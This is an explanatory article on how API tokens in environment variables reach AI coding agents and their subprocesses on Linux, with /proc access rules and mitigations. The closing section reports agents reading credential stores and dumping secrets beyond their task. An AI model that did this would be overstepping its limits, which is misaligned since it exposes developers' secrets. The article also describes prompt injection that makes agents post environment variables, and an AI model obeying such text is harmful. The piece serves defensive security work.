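# Credentials in the process environments of AI coding agents: exposure through /proc, and scoped, short-lived tokens

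## Environment variables, processes and tokens

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands to finish a software task. Much of that work needs credentials, such as downloading private code, calling a paid service or proposing a change to a shared codebase. Developers often supply these credentials as environment variables, which are named text values that a program receives when it starts and by default passes to the programs it starts.

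Suppose a developer wants an agent to propose changes on GitHub. In a terminal, she runs an `export` command that puts her GitHub API token into the environment of the shell, the program that reads her typed commands. She then starts the agent from the same shell. The agent starts a test runner to check its edits and an MCP server to search the company's documentation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The shell, the agent, the test runner and the MCP server now each have a copy of the token, although the test runner and the MCP server do not need it.

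API keys can enter a coding agent's environment through normal, documented use. Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a reference page for its agent Claude Code, tells users to set variables in the shell before launching the agent, and the variables it lists include several for API keys. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) explains that a secret in Claude Code's environment then passes to the shell commands the agent runs and the local MCP servers it starts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can pass on fewer variables, because it has a setting that controls which ones its subprocesses receive, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

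### How a process gets its environment

A process is a running program, with its own memory and a numeric process ID (PID). When one process starts another, the first is called the parent and the second the child. On Linux, the parent usually calls `fork`, which creates the child as a near copy of the parent, and the child then calls `execve`, which loads the new program. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, the child inherits a copy of its parent's environment at the fork, and `execve` passes the new program a list of strings, by convention in the form "name=value". The parent can withhold a variable by leaving it off that list.

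Because the child has its own copy of the variables, later changes in either the parent or the child do not affect the other. If the developer deletes the variable from her shell after launching the agent, or the test runner deletes its copy, the agent still has its own. A program she starts from an unrelated terminal window does not receive the token, and neither does an MCP server that runs on another company's computer and communicates with the agent over the network. But a software library that the test runner loads can read the variables directly, because it runs inside the test runner's process.

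Shells also let a user set a variable for a single command by typing the assignment in front of it. This keeps the token out of the shell's environment and out of unrelated commands. It does not help much when the command is a coding agent, because the agent's child processes inherit its environment.

Linux also records a numeric user ID (UID) for each process, which identifies the user it runs as. A child process normally inherits its parent's UID, so every program in the example runs as the developer and can generally open any file she can. Processes with the same UID can usually also read each other's starting environment variables, which Linux presents in a file for each process, `/proc/PID/environ`.

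### Why secrets ended up in the environment

Storing secrets in environment variables became standard largely as an alternative to a worse practice, writing them into source code. The best-known recommendation to do this is in "The Twelve-Factor App", a set of rules for building web applications. Heroku, a company that hosts such applications, created it in 2011, when container-based deployment was just emerging (Katz, 2024, *Twelve-Factor App Methodology is now Open Source*).

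The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* defines configuration as everything likely to vary between deployments of the same program, including credentials to external services. It requires strict separation of configuration from code, and the test is whether the team could publish the codebase at any moment "without compromising any credentials". Configuration files kept out of the repository, which holds the project's code and its history, would pass. *III. Config* still recommends environment variables instead, because people add such files to the repository by mistake and scatter them in different places and formats. Variables are easy to change between deployments, work with any programming language or operating system, and are unlikely to end up in the repository by accident.

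Those advantages explain why the practice lasted. The newsletter article *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created* notes that most hosting services let a team change a variable without redeploying the application, and it still calls the environment a great solution for most teams.

The advice covers where to keep a credential so that it stays out of the code. It does not discuss who can read the variable once the application is running, and it does not guarantee that the secret is safe from other programs on the same machine. DEVOPSdigest's *Security and the Twelve-Factor App* points out that once a team has moved its secrets out of the code, their safety depends on the security of the environment that holds them. The security warning about environment variables in the Linux manual page concerns users who trick a system command by giving it unusual values, and does not mention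 disclosure.

The omission may matter little for a web application on its own server, where the application is often the only substantial program and its developers chose every command it runs. A developer's laptop runs many programs, and a coding agent adds commands that no one chose in advance.

### What a token permits, and for how long

An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and an API token is a string that the sender attaches to show that it has permission. Most tokens in this subject are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. (OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service on someone's behalf.) The service checks that the token is valid but asks for no further proof of identity, so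 a stolen copy works as well as the original.

The scope of a token is the set of actions and resources it permits. One token might only let its holder read a single repository, while another might let its holder change or delete every repository the developer owns. A service should refuse a request that exceeds the token's scope, and the OAuth standard defines the error "insufficient_scope" for this case. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends giving a token only the privileges its particular use requires, partly because this reduces the damage if the token leaks.

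A token's lifetime is how long it works. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's specification expires after 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A static key stays valid until someone revokes it by telling the service to stop accepting it. Revocation disables every copy at once, including copies that the owner does not know about.

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and cancelling the old one. Changing a variable in the parent shell does not change it in a process that is already running. Claude Code, for example, reads shell variables at startup, so a new value takes effect at the next launch. To rotate without an interruption, a team needs a period in which the old and new credentials are both valid, and a stolen copy of the old one still works until that period ends.

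Sender-constrained tokens also make copying a token less useful. They work only if the client can prove that it knows a secret, typically a private key. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend them to prevent the misuse of stolen tokens. The protection depends on how well the private key is hidden, and a key stored in the same environment as the token would add little.

### What a coding agent adds

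A compiler or a test runner may run with the same access as a coding agent. It runs under the developer's UID, inherits her environment variables, and can open her files. The agent differs in how it selects its actions.

In traditional software, programmers largely fix the sequence of steps in advance. An agent decides its steps as it goes, based on the task and what it has read so far, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The language model plans, then calls tools. Some tools fetch information, such as a file's contents or search results, and others write files or run commands. The output of each call goes back to the model and influences the next. A developer who asks for a bug fix therefore does not know beforehand which commands will run. The agent may print its environment to find out why a build fails, so any credentials stored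 there can leak without an attacker. Soldani points out that when Claude Code runs a command that prints a variable, the value enters the session's transcript as plain text.

Much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Bug reports, web pages, documentation for downloaded packages and replies from MCP servers all reach the model as text, alongside the developer's request. Prompt injection is text in this material that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. For example, someone might describe a plausible fault in a bug report and ask whoever investigates it to include the machine's environment variables in the reply. A human programmer would probably find the request odd, but an agent may comply, and it has both the variables and the means to post them.

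Kim and colleagues call this version indirect because the attacker plants text where the agent will find it, without interacting with the agent. They consider this the most constrained position for an attacker, and also highly realistic. In the direct version, the attacker controls part of the user's input to the agent. An MCP server can also mislead an agent by putting instructions in a tool's name or description.

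Ordinary software is also at risk, since a malicious package that a build downloads can read the environment with no language model involved. But that attacker has to get code onto the machine and have something run it, while an attacker targeting an agent may only need to give it text to read.

The restrictions developers can place on an agent differ by product. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex by default runs without network access and, on a developer's machine, inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with rules for when it must stop and ask. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It covers only shell commands, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, according to Anthropic's sandbox guide. A sandbox does not necessarily remove secrets. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit the agent's environment variables unless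 the user has listed variables to withhold or turned on a separate filter. Written instructions are weaker still. Soldani calls a sentence in a project file that tells the agent not to read secrets "a preference, not enforcement".

### Jobs and runners

The same inheritance happens on build servers. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automated builds and tests. A workflow file in a project's repository describes one or more jobs. An event, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code) or a new comment, starts them. Each job is a series of steps, many of them shell commands, and runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub provides a new virtual machine as the runner for each job, but organisations can also connect their own machines, which may keep files from one job to the next.

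Maintainers store secrets in GitHub's settings, and the workflow file often passes them to a step as environment variables. If that step starts a coding agent, the agent and its child processes hold the secrets, as they do on a laptop. But usually nobody is present to refuse a command, and on a public repository the text the agent reads may come from anyone with a GitHub account.

### Filter, broker, narrow, shorten

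The first of four remedies is environment filtering, which removes secret variables before the agent starts a child process. Codex can give child processes an empty or reduced environment, and it can automatically filter out variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Claude Code has a similar option that identifies credentials by their names or the format of their values, but Soldani reports that it doesn't remove GitHub tokens, so the token in the opening example would still reach the child process. Filtering also leaves the secrets in the agent's own environment.

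A credential broker is a separate trusted program that holds the real token and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent's environment contains only a placeholder, which is useless to anyone who copies it. However, an agent compromised by prompt injection can still send requests through the broker, which will attach the real token to any request its rules allow.

Narrowing a token's scope limits the harm if a copy leaks or the agent misuses its legitimate access. Soldani calls this the main control on damage after exposure. Narrow scoping depends on the developer knowing in advance what the task needs, which is harder when the agent picks its own steps, and on the service offering permissions fine enough to match.

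A shorter token lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. Someone who finds a one-hour token in an old log file can't use it, whereas a static key found there might still give full access. A short lifetime gives very little protection against a thief who uses the token within seconds, and something on the machine must still be able to prove that it is entitled to the next token.

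## Who may read another process's environment on Linux

Linux gives every running process a directory under `/proc`, named after the process's PID. The files in it take up no disk space because the kernel, the core of the operating system, generates their contents when a program reads them. One of these files, `environ`, contains the environment the process started with. For process 4100, its path is `/proc/4100/environ`.

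### What the file contains

According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), `/proc/pid/environ` holds the environment that `execve` set when the process's current program started. The file does not show changes the program later makes to its environment.

At `execve`, the kernel copies the text of each environment variable into the new program's memory and records where that block begins and ends. Reading `/proc/<pid>/environ` returns the bytes between those two points. When a program deletes a variable, it usually removes only an entry from a separate list of pointers and leaves the text in place. An agent can therefore load its token at startup and delete the variable, and another process that can read the agent's `environ` file can still find the token there. To remove it, the agent would have to overwrite the original text or call `execve` again with an environment that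 omits the token.

When a developer exports her GitHub token in a terminal, the token does not appear in the shell's own `/proc/<pid>/environ` file, because the shell was already running. It does appear in the agent's file, because the agent started afterwards, and in the file of every program to which the agent passes the variable.

### The access check, step by step

The kernel decides who may read the file with a check called `PTRACE_MODE_READ_FSCREDS`. The check is named after `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to inspect and control other processes, but Linux applies the same permission rules to many other ways of looking into a process. `READ` is less strict than the other mode, `ATTACH`, which covers operations such as attaching a debugger or writing to another process's memory. `FSCREDS` means that the kernel checks the reader's filesystem user and group IDs, which are almost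 always the same as its effective IDs.

The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* gives the steps in this order:

1. If the reader and the target are threads of the same process, the kernel allows access.
2. Otherwise the reader's user ID must match the target's real, effective and saved user IDs, and the group IDs must match in the same way. A reader with the `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` capability is exempt. (Capabilities are the separate powers into which Linux divides the authority of root, the administrator account.)
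3. The target's "dumpable" attribute must be 1, unless the reader has `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`.
4. The kernel's security modules must agree. One module always runs. It requires the reader and the target to be in the same user namespace, which is a separate set of user IDs and privileges that sandboxes often create, and it requires the reader to have every capability the target has. `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` in the target's namespace again exempts the reader. Optional modules such as SELinux can add rules of their own.
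5. If no step has refused access, the kernel allows it.

Ordinary file permissions also apply, and they let only the owner read the file. An agent and the programs it starts normally meet all these conditions because they have the same user and group IDs, are dumpable, and have no special capabilities.

Colomar and Estes (2020), in *documentation is incorrect about access checking threads in same thread group*, described the first step as a mistake in the manual because a thread can never attach to another thread of its own process. Jann Horn replied in the same discussion that the step is correct. The kernel refuses the attachment for a separate reason, and reads within one process always succeed.

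The dumpable attribute mainly determines whether Linux may save a copy of a process's memory when it crashes. The Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026) explains that the value is normally 1. The kernel resets it, by default to 0, when a process changes its effective user ID or starts a program that gives it extra privileges. A process can also set its own value to 0. Linus Torvalds, who wrote a fix to the dumpable check in May 2026, remarked that access checks are "not what this flag was designed for" (Canepa and Torvalds, *ptrace*, 2026). Since November 2016, the kernel had skipped the dumpable check for exiting processes that had already released their memory. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) shows that an attacker could use this gap to take over files that a privileged program had open. The gap did not expose environments, because they are released with the memory.

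The kernel's documentation appears to contradict this order. According to a paragraph added by Nakryiko (2025), in *docs,procfs*, reading another process's `environ` requires either `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` or `CAP_PERFMON`, a capability meant for performance-monitoring tools. Taken literally, this would stop a developer's ordinary programs from reading each other's environments. The code in a related patch by Nakryiko (2025), in *mm,procfs*, is more permissive. It allows a read if the two processes share the same memory, if the reader passes the `ptrace` check, or if the reader has `CAP_PERFMON`. A process with matching IDs can pass the `ptrace` check without any capability. The documentation therefore describes what a reader needs when the IDs differ but omits the case of matching IDs, which matters most for a coding agent. The code checks `CAP_PERFMON` last, so a monitoring tool that has it can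 pass even after failing the dumpable step, although file permissions still apply.

### One machine, two users

Suppose user 1000 runs an agent that has a GitHub token in its environment. The agent has started an MCP server and a test runner, and it removed the token from the environment of both. User 1001 runs an unrelated process on the same machine. None of the four processes has special capabilities, and the only optional security module active is Yama, which restricts debugging.

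| Setting | Can the test runner read the agent's environment? | Can the MCP server read the test runner's? | Can user 1001's process read the agent's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | Yes | No |
| `hidepid` set to 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yama's `ptrace_scope` set to 1, 2 or 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent makes itself non-dumpable | No | Yes | No |
| Test runner in its own PID namespace, with its own `/proc` | No | Yes | No |
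| Test runner in its own user namespace | No | Yes | No |
| Test runner runs as user 1002 | No | No | No |

User 1001's process fails the ID match in every row, and user 1000's processes fail it too if they try to read the environment of user 1001's process. Root can read all of these processes' environments. If a developer's account can become root without a password, any program she runs can too, and the restrictions behind the "No" entries then give little protection.

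The `hidepid` mount option for `/proc` restricts what users can learn about each other's processes. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc(5)*, a value of 1 stops users from opening files in the `/proc` directories of other users' processes, and 2 also hides those directories. Neither value restricts access to a user's own processes. The Linux kernel documentation describes a newer value, `ptraceable`, which shows users only the processes they could trace, including their own. `hidepid` does protect command lines, which every user can read by default. Without it, another ordinary user can read a token passed as a command-line argument, but still cannot read one stored in the environment.

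**Yama.** Yama's `ptrace_scope` setting does not stop one process from reading another's environment at any level, because it restricts only `ATTACH` checks and reading `environ` needs only a `READ` check. The setting was designed for a similar problem. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* warns that an attacker who compromises one of a user's programs, such as a chat client, can attach to her other programs and extract more credentials. At level 1, the default where Yama is installed, a process can attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has named it as a permitted debugger. Level 2 reserves attaching for processes with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, and level 3 disables attaching. Qualys recommended level 2 as a temporary defence against the 2026 bug because the public exploits depended on an `ATTACH` check, but that level leaves environments as readable as before.

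**A non-dumpable agent.** The agent can protect its file by setting its dumpable attribute to 0. Root then owns the files in the agent's `/proc` directory, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)*, and the third step of the access check refuses other processes of the same user. `ssh-agent`, which holds a user's SSH keys, already does this. The agent has to make the change itself after it starts. A wrapper script cannot make it beforehand, because starting an ordinary program sets the attribute back to 1, as Kerrisk, a maintainer of the Linux manual pages, noted. Programs that the agent starts become dumpable again for the same reason, so the protection does little if any of them receives the token. Making the agent non-dumpable also prevents its owner from attaching a debugger to it or getting a core dump after a crash.

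Containers use PID namespaces to give a group of processes its own numbering, starting at 1 (Linux man-pages, *pid_namespaces(7)*). Processes outside the namespace can see those inside it, but not vice versa. A sandbox must also mount a new `/proc` for the namespace, or the test runner can still find the agent's directory in the old one.

A test runner in **a separate user namespace** cannot read the agent's environment, even if it can see the agent's `/proc` directory and has the same user ID, because it lacks `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` in the agent's namespace. The protection doesn't extend the other way, because a process outside the runner's namespace that belongs to the user who created that namespace has every capability within it, including `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. According to the Linux man-pages, a program that sandboxes itself this way weakens Yama's protection against the user's other processes.

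Running the test runner as **a separate user** is the only setting in the table that separates it from both of the other programs. This is inconvenient because the test runner must still read and write the developer's project files, so someone has to set up the permissions.

### Why a cleaned child can still find the token

Suppose an agent, process 4100, starts a test runner as process 4200. The agent leaves the token out of the environment list it passes to `execve`, so `/proc/4200/environ` does not contain it. If the test runner prints its environment variables to a log, the token will not be among them.

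Suppose one of the packages the test runner loads is malicious. Any process can get its parent's PID from the kernel, here 4100, so the package opens `/proc/4100/environ`. The user and group IDs match, the agent is dumpable, and Yama does not restrict reading, so the kernel returns the agent's starting environment, including the token. If a shell sits between the agent and the test runner, the package can search the user's other processes in `/proc` for the agent. The MCP server could do the same, although it is not the test runner's parent or child. The technique has worked against coding agents in GitHub Actions.

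Environment filtering alone therefore prevents accidental leaks from the child but does not stop a child from deliberately reading another process's environment through /proc. Preventing that also requires one of the settings in the table that change "Yes" to "No".

At least one operator relies on this access deliberately. derio-net's *Git Credentials Without a Shell* describes a container for coding agents in which Kubernetes, a system for running containers, gives a GitHub token to process 1 at startup. People who connected over SSH got a fresh environment without the token. The operator first fixed this with a line in the shell's startup file, but git commands run by the VS Code editor failed because they did not load that file. The operator then configured git to read the token from process 1's environment each time it needs one. This works because process 1 and Claude both run as UID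 1000.

derio-net calls this "strictly more secure" than exporting the token in each shell. Other users cannot read the file, the token is never written to disk, and fewer shells have a copy that could leak. Those are real advantages against other users and accidents. They do not help against an agent that follows injected instructions, because the agent runs as UID 1000 too and can read the file as easily as git can. The reduction in copies is also smaller than it sounds. SSH's server and the other services that process 1 starts still inherit the token, and in the operator's own test, a shell started directly in the container had it as well. When the token changes, the operator has to restart the container, since process 1's file keeps the old value.

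### macOS and Windows

Neither macOS nor Windows has `/proc/PID/environ`, but on both, a user's programs can read each other's environments in other ways. On macOS, a program can ask the kernel for the starting arguments and environment of another process that belongs to the same user, and the `ps` command can display them. macOS withholds the environment of some specially protected programs. On Windows, a program can by default read the memory of the same user's other processes, including their environment variables, unless the target has a higher integrity level, as a program running with administrator rights does. A developer who moves her agent from Linux to either system should still assume that her other programs can read its environment.

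### Does hiding the token from the same user achieve anything?

The best argument for keeping tokens in environment variables is that the alternatives offer no real protection against programs running under the user's own account. If a developer moves her token into a file that only she can open, a malicious package running under her account can open it too, because Linux treats the package as her. The package may also be able to read the token from the agent's memory once the agent has loaded it, or it could edit her shell's startup file and capture the token the next time she enters it. On this view, `/proc/PID/environ` gives an attacker nothing new, and moving secrets around within one account is a waste of time.

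This is mostly right for a malicious program that runs without restrictions on a developer's laptop. Owner-only permissions on a token file stop user 1001, whom the kernel already prevents from reading the agent's environment, but they do not stop the test runner.

Access to another process's memory is less certain. Reading it through `/proc/PID/mem` requires an `ATTACH` check, as Nakryiko points out, and Yama restricts those. At Yama's default level, a test runner cannot attach to the agent that started it, but it can read the agent's environment. So a token that the agent loads into memory from elsewhere is harder to steal than one in its starting environment. An attacker who gains root can bypass this restriction, and malicious packages have read secrets from process memory in real attacks.

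The argument also assumes that all of the user's programs can open all of her files, which a sandbox is meant to prevent. A sandbox can deny the test runner access to the folder where the developer keeps her keys, even though the test runner has her UID. That rule doesn't protect a variable that the agent has already copied into the test runner's environment, as Claude Code does by default. Moving the token into a file that the sandbox blocks therefore helps protect it, provided the sandbox also blocks the agent's entry in `/proc`.

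Containers weaken the assumption further. An agent's container often includes the project and its tools but none of the developer's SSH keys, browser data or other repositories, so a token in the container's environment may be the most valuable thing a malicious package can reach. Keeping the token with a process outside the container would protect it much better than moving it to a file inside, which the package could also read.

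The same-user argument also leaves out accidental leaks. A crash reporter may attach all environment variables to its report, or a build script may print them. These programs are very unlikely to open a token file by chance, but they receive environment variables automatically.

When a user asked how to load a stored credential into an environment variable, systemd developer Lennart Poettering (2023), in *How to get Credential into Environment variable?*, replied that systemd would not support it. (systemd is the program that starts and manages background services on most Linux distributions.) He called environment variables "an awful way to pass credentials to services", mainly because child processes inherit them by default, even across security boundaries. He also complained that "there's zero access control on them". The access control complaint is too strong for `/proc`, where the kernel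 checks each reader, but it is fair for inheritance, since a child receives its copy without any check.

### Moving the token elsewhere on the machine

**A protected file** is the simplest alternative. The developer saves the token in a file that only user 1000 can read, and the agent opens it when it needs the token. The agent's environment then contains at most the file's location, so the test runner and the MCP server no longer inherit the token by accident, though both can still open the file. However, the file remains on disk, where the developer might back it up or commit it to a repository, a problem environment variables were supposed to solve. Rotation becomes easier, because an agent that reads the file each time will pick up a new token without a restart.

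**systemd credentials** are a more controlled version of the same idea, for programs that run as services. systemd places each credential in a file when the service starts and removes the file when the service stops. The file is in memory that Linux does not write to disk, and only the service's user can read it. The administrator can encrypt the stored original with a key from the machine's security chip. Child processes inherit the location of the credentials but not their contents, and the kernel checks permissions each time a program opens one.

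If the agent in the example ran as a service, user 1001 could not read its credentials. The test runner could, because it belongs to the same service and runs as the same user. The MCP server could run as a separate service, and systemd can give each service a private view of the file system in which the other's credentials do not appear. This does not fully separate two services with the same UID, because one can still reach the other's files through `/proc/PID/root` if it passes the same permission check as for `environ`. The MCP server would therefore also need its own user.

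Setting the token as an ordinary variable in the service's configuration would be worse than exporting it in a terminal. The manual page for systemd's execution settings says that environment variables are "not suitable for passing secrets" and warns that unprivileged programs can read a service's configured variables by requesting them from systemd over D-Bus, a system for messages between programs. User 1001 could therefore obtain the token even though the kernel would refuse that user access to the agent's `environ` file.

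Many tools accept a token only as an environment variable. For those, Poettering suggests a short script that reads the credential, exports it and starts the tool. The stored copy stays protected, but the token is then in the tool's starting environment, where the test runner can read it again.

**The kernel keyring** stores secrets in the kernel's own memory, so there is no file to copy and nothing in `environ`. The protection depends on which keyring the agent uses. All of user 1000's processes can reach the user keyring, so a token stored there is available to the test runner and the MCP server. Child processes inherit the session keyring, so a token there is exposed to much the same processes. The process keyring belongs to one process and is not shared with its children or siblings, so the test runner cannot request a token stored there from the kernel. But the agent must first get the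 token from somewhere, and it loses the keyring whenever it restarts.

The kernel also has a type of key, called "logon", that programs can store but never read back. Only the kernel can use its contents, for example to connect to a network drive. This type doesn't suit a coding agent's GitHub token, because the agent has to read the token to put it into a web request.

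## What Claude Code and Codex read during one small edit

In March 2026 the company grith recorded which files Claude Code and Codex opened while each made the same small change to a program. grith, which makes a security proxy that intercepts coding agents' operations and can block them, published the results in *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex*. Claude Code tried to open the `environ` file of every process on the machine, and the kernel allowed about a third of the attempts. Codex did not try to open any.

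### The task and the trace

The test project was a small Node.js service for managing user accounts. One of its routes created new users without checking the data it received. grith asked each agent to validate the name, email address and password, and to return an error if any of them was invalid. The change needed about 20 lines in one file, and both agents got it right.

Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex CLI 0.113.0 ran unattended on one Ubuntu 24.04 computer with Linux kernel 6.17.0. Every run started from a fresh copy of the project. grith used `strace` to trace the agents' system calls, which are the requests a process makes to the kernel (*strace(1)*). The trace recorded each time an agent, or any process it started, opened a file, listed a directory, started a program or made a network connection.

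| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 17.9 seconds | 42.2 seconds |
| Different files opened for reading | 2,779 | 303 |
| Directory listings | 368 | 750 |
| `environ` files it tried to open | 752 (756 in a second run) | 0 |
| `environ` files it opened | 256 (254 in the second run) | 0 |

The total number of files is a poor measure of credential exposure because, as grith acknowledges, most of those counted for Claude Code were its own plugins, settings and software modules. The `environ` files matter more because they belonged to other programs. Of the 256 that opened in the first run, 56 belonged to Firefox, 27 to terminal sessions, 15 to the VS Code editor, 13 to Zoom, 7 to other Claude Code sessions and 6 to Slack. Codex sessions and Node.js programs accounted for 4 each, the GNOME keyring for 3 and a database client for 1. grith does not name the programs behind the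 other 120. It says the 256 files covered every process running under the current user, which is consistent with the kernel's same-user rule.

The list probably looks worse than it is. A browser opened from the desktop menu has the desktop session's variables, which don't normally include a token that the user exported in a terminal. Such a token is more likely to be in the terminal sessions, the Node.js programs or the other agents. grith did not publish the contents of any of the files, so readers can't tell whether any of them held a credential.

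grith singles out the GNOME keyring, which stores passwords and keys for the desktop. The keyring's environment does not contain the stored secrets, but grith points out that it does contain the address at which other programs can contact the keyring. This adds very little, since programs in a desktop session normally receive the same address in their own environments. Claude Code almost certainly had it already.

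The scan matters more because it implies that filtering the agent's own environment may not keep credentials from the agent. Suppose a developer exports her GitHub token in one terminal and starts a development server there, then starts her agent in a second terminal that does not have the token. The agent's own environment does not contain the token, but the development server's `environ` file does, and the agent can open it. A developer who wants to know which credentials her agent can reach has to consider every process running under her account.

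### How each agent picks up the user's variables

grith describes the scan as a legitimate way for Claude Code to inherit the variables of the shell that started it, including API keys that the user exports in `.zshrc`, a shell startup file. It says that a program launched from a terminal has no other way to read them on Linux.

This is wrong, because Claude Code inherits the shell's exported variables when it starts. Users can also set variables in a settings file. Neither method requires a search through `/proc`. The shell's own `environ` file would not contain the keys that grith mentions, because the shell runs `.zshrc` after it starts. A program that needed its parent's `environ` file could also open that one file instead of trying 752. The scan therefore probably had another purpose.

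Codex, by contrast, started a login shell before each command. A login shell first runs the scripts that set up a user's session. In the trace, these were `/etc/profile` and every script in `/etc/profile.d`. A login shell also runs the user's own profile file, so a key exported there reaches the command.

grith presents the `/proc` scan and the login shell as two mechanisms for the same goal, but Codex also gets variables by ordinary inheritance. Fitch investigated a past bug in which Codex silently removed a variable that tells programs where to find their software libraries. Users could see the variable in their shells, yet it was empty in the commands that Codex ran. Programs failed because they depended on inheriting it.

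Codex can leave a key out of the variables it passes to a command, but if the user's profile file exports the key, the login shell will set it again before the command runs. To keep the key from the command, the developer would also have to remove it from the profile file.

Claude Code may also get variables from `.env` files, where developers keep a project's settings, often including its keys. The security company Knostic reports that Claude Code appears to load these files without asking. Dor Munis first noticed the behaviour when Claude Code's login command failed with a proxy authentication error. If Knostic is right, Claude Code can receive a project's keys even when the developer starts it from a shell with no secrets in it.

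### What the trace leaves open

grith's headline refers to "reads", but the trace recorded only the opening of files. grith left out the system calls that read and write data, to keep the logs manageable. A successful open shows that the kernel would have let the process read the environment. It does not show that the process read it, kept any of it or passed it to the language model.

It's also unclear which program opened the files. `strace` followed every process that Claude Code started, and coding agents start many. According to SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of recorded Claude and Codex sessions at the University of Washington, agents do most of their work through the shell. grith's results can mislead, for example, about `~/.npmrc`, a file that contains a token for publishing JavaScript packages. Both agents opened it, although the task had nothing to do with publishing, because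 each ran `npm`, the JavaScript package manager, which always reads that file when it starts.

Something similar could explain the `environ` files. `ps`, the standard command for listing processes, gets its information from `/proc`, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The /proc Filesystem*. In a 2002 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Schultz complained that `ps` opened five files for every process, including `stat`, `status`, `cmdline` and `environ`, apparently whether or not it needed them. Schultz added that opening `environ` would fail for most processes unless the user was root. grith's trace has almost the same pattern. The same four files appear for processes from PID 1 upwards, and most of the attempts to open `environ` failed. Red Hat's *Why does the ps command iterate through all /proc/&lt;PID&gt;/ files* confirms that on three later versions of Red Hat's Linux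 distribution, `ps` still went through every process's directory when the user asked about only one process.

A coding agent might run `ps` innocently, for example to find out which editor is open. But Schultz was describing software more than twenty years older than the version in Ubuntu 24.04, and Red Hat does not mention `environ`. grith names only `git` and `npm` among the programs that Claude Code started. A plugin could also be responsible, since the test machine had several installed and Claude Code was updating two plugin collections during the task. The raw log would probably show which program was responsible, because `strace` labels each call with the PID of the process that made it. The source code could also help, but Claude Code is closed source, as Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) notes.

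Other details also suggest that grith's measurements are better than its explanations. It reports that Codex connected to OpenAI through port 65535 instead of 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and warns that a firewall might block this. Codex was more likely looking up an address. Its Linux version is built with musl, a C library that opens a dummy connection to port 65535 when it chooses between several addresses for a server, and sends nothing over it. Grith's counts would normally omit the real connection, because it would first return an "in progress" error code and grith excluded calls that returned errors.

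grith also has a product to sell. Its account ends with an invitation to join the waiting list for software that would display, score and block exactly the operations it describes. This is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "blast radius", but less of a reason to doubt the counts. grith published the test project and its analysis scripts, and it says plainly that nothing it saw was malicious.

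### Later versions

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the trace, and nobody else seems to have repeated it. The closest thing to a follow-up is grith's *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, which covers Claude Code 2.1.250 and Codex CLI 0.149.1. This time grith ran each agent five times and asked it only to reply "ok", so that everything grith recorded was startup behaviour.

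In the median run, Claude Code started 4 processes and Codex started 111. Codex still used login shells, seven in each session, and Claude Code used none. grith gives counts for processes, network activity and changes to files, but not for `environ` files, so its later test doesn't show whether Claude Code still performs the scan. If it does, the process responsible should be much easier to find among only four.

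About 96 of Codex's 111 processes were the same command, `lsb_release`, which reports the Linux distribution. In March, grith had seen this command five times and attributed it to the scripts that login shells run. In the later sessions, the first call came about 63 milliseconds after the start, before Codex had opened any shell, and grith now says it doesn't know the cause. The earlier explanation may have been correct for the earlier version of Codex, but this is a second case in which a plausible explanation for an agent's call has become doubtful.

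grith also admits to a mistake that it caught before publication. The first version of its analysis selected events by time of day, and attributed the network traffic of another session on the machine to the agent it was testing. The March trace is less vulnerable to this error, because `strace` follows only the processes that descend from the one it starts.

### Agents that look for credentials on their own

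Ordinary code most likely ran the `/proc` scan and would do the same whatever the user asked for. A language model can also start looking for credentials during a task without instructions from an attacker.

In *'I leaked secrets'* (TechRadar, 22 November 2026), Udinmwen reports that an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all of the computer's variables instead, and exposed live passwords. According to the article's full title, the assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions.

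The account probably came from NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses. TechRadar tagged the article with the names of the company and its product AI Scout. Like grith, NordLayer benefits if employers worry about what AI assistants do on their networks. The assistant's admission is also weak evidence by itself, because a model's description of its past actions is generated text and can be wrong. The story is still believable because printing all the settings is an ordinary way to find one of them, and human programmers do it too.

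grith's *Wait* describes a more detailed case. One of the company's developers had asked Codex to investigate a networking bug in grith's own code. He had turned off Codex's approval prompts and sandbox and was running it under grith's software instead. Codex's processes began trying to open files all over the disk. They reached the folders that hold keys for Amazon's cloud service, for SSH and for the encryption program GnuPG, along with the secrets folder of an unrelated project. grith's software logged 2,090 such operations in about four and a half minutes. It held the attempts on real credential stores for the developer to approve or deny, and the company says Codex never read any of those stores. Half an hour later, Codex's processes did the same in the system's own directories.

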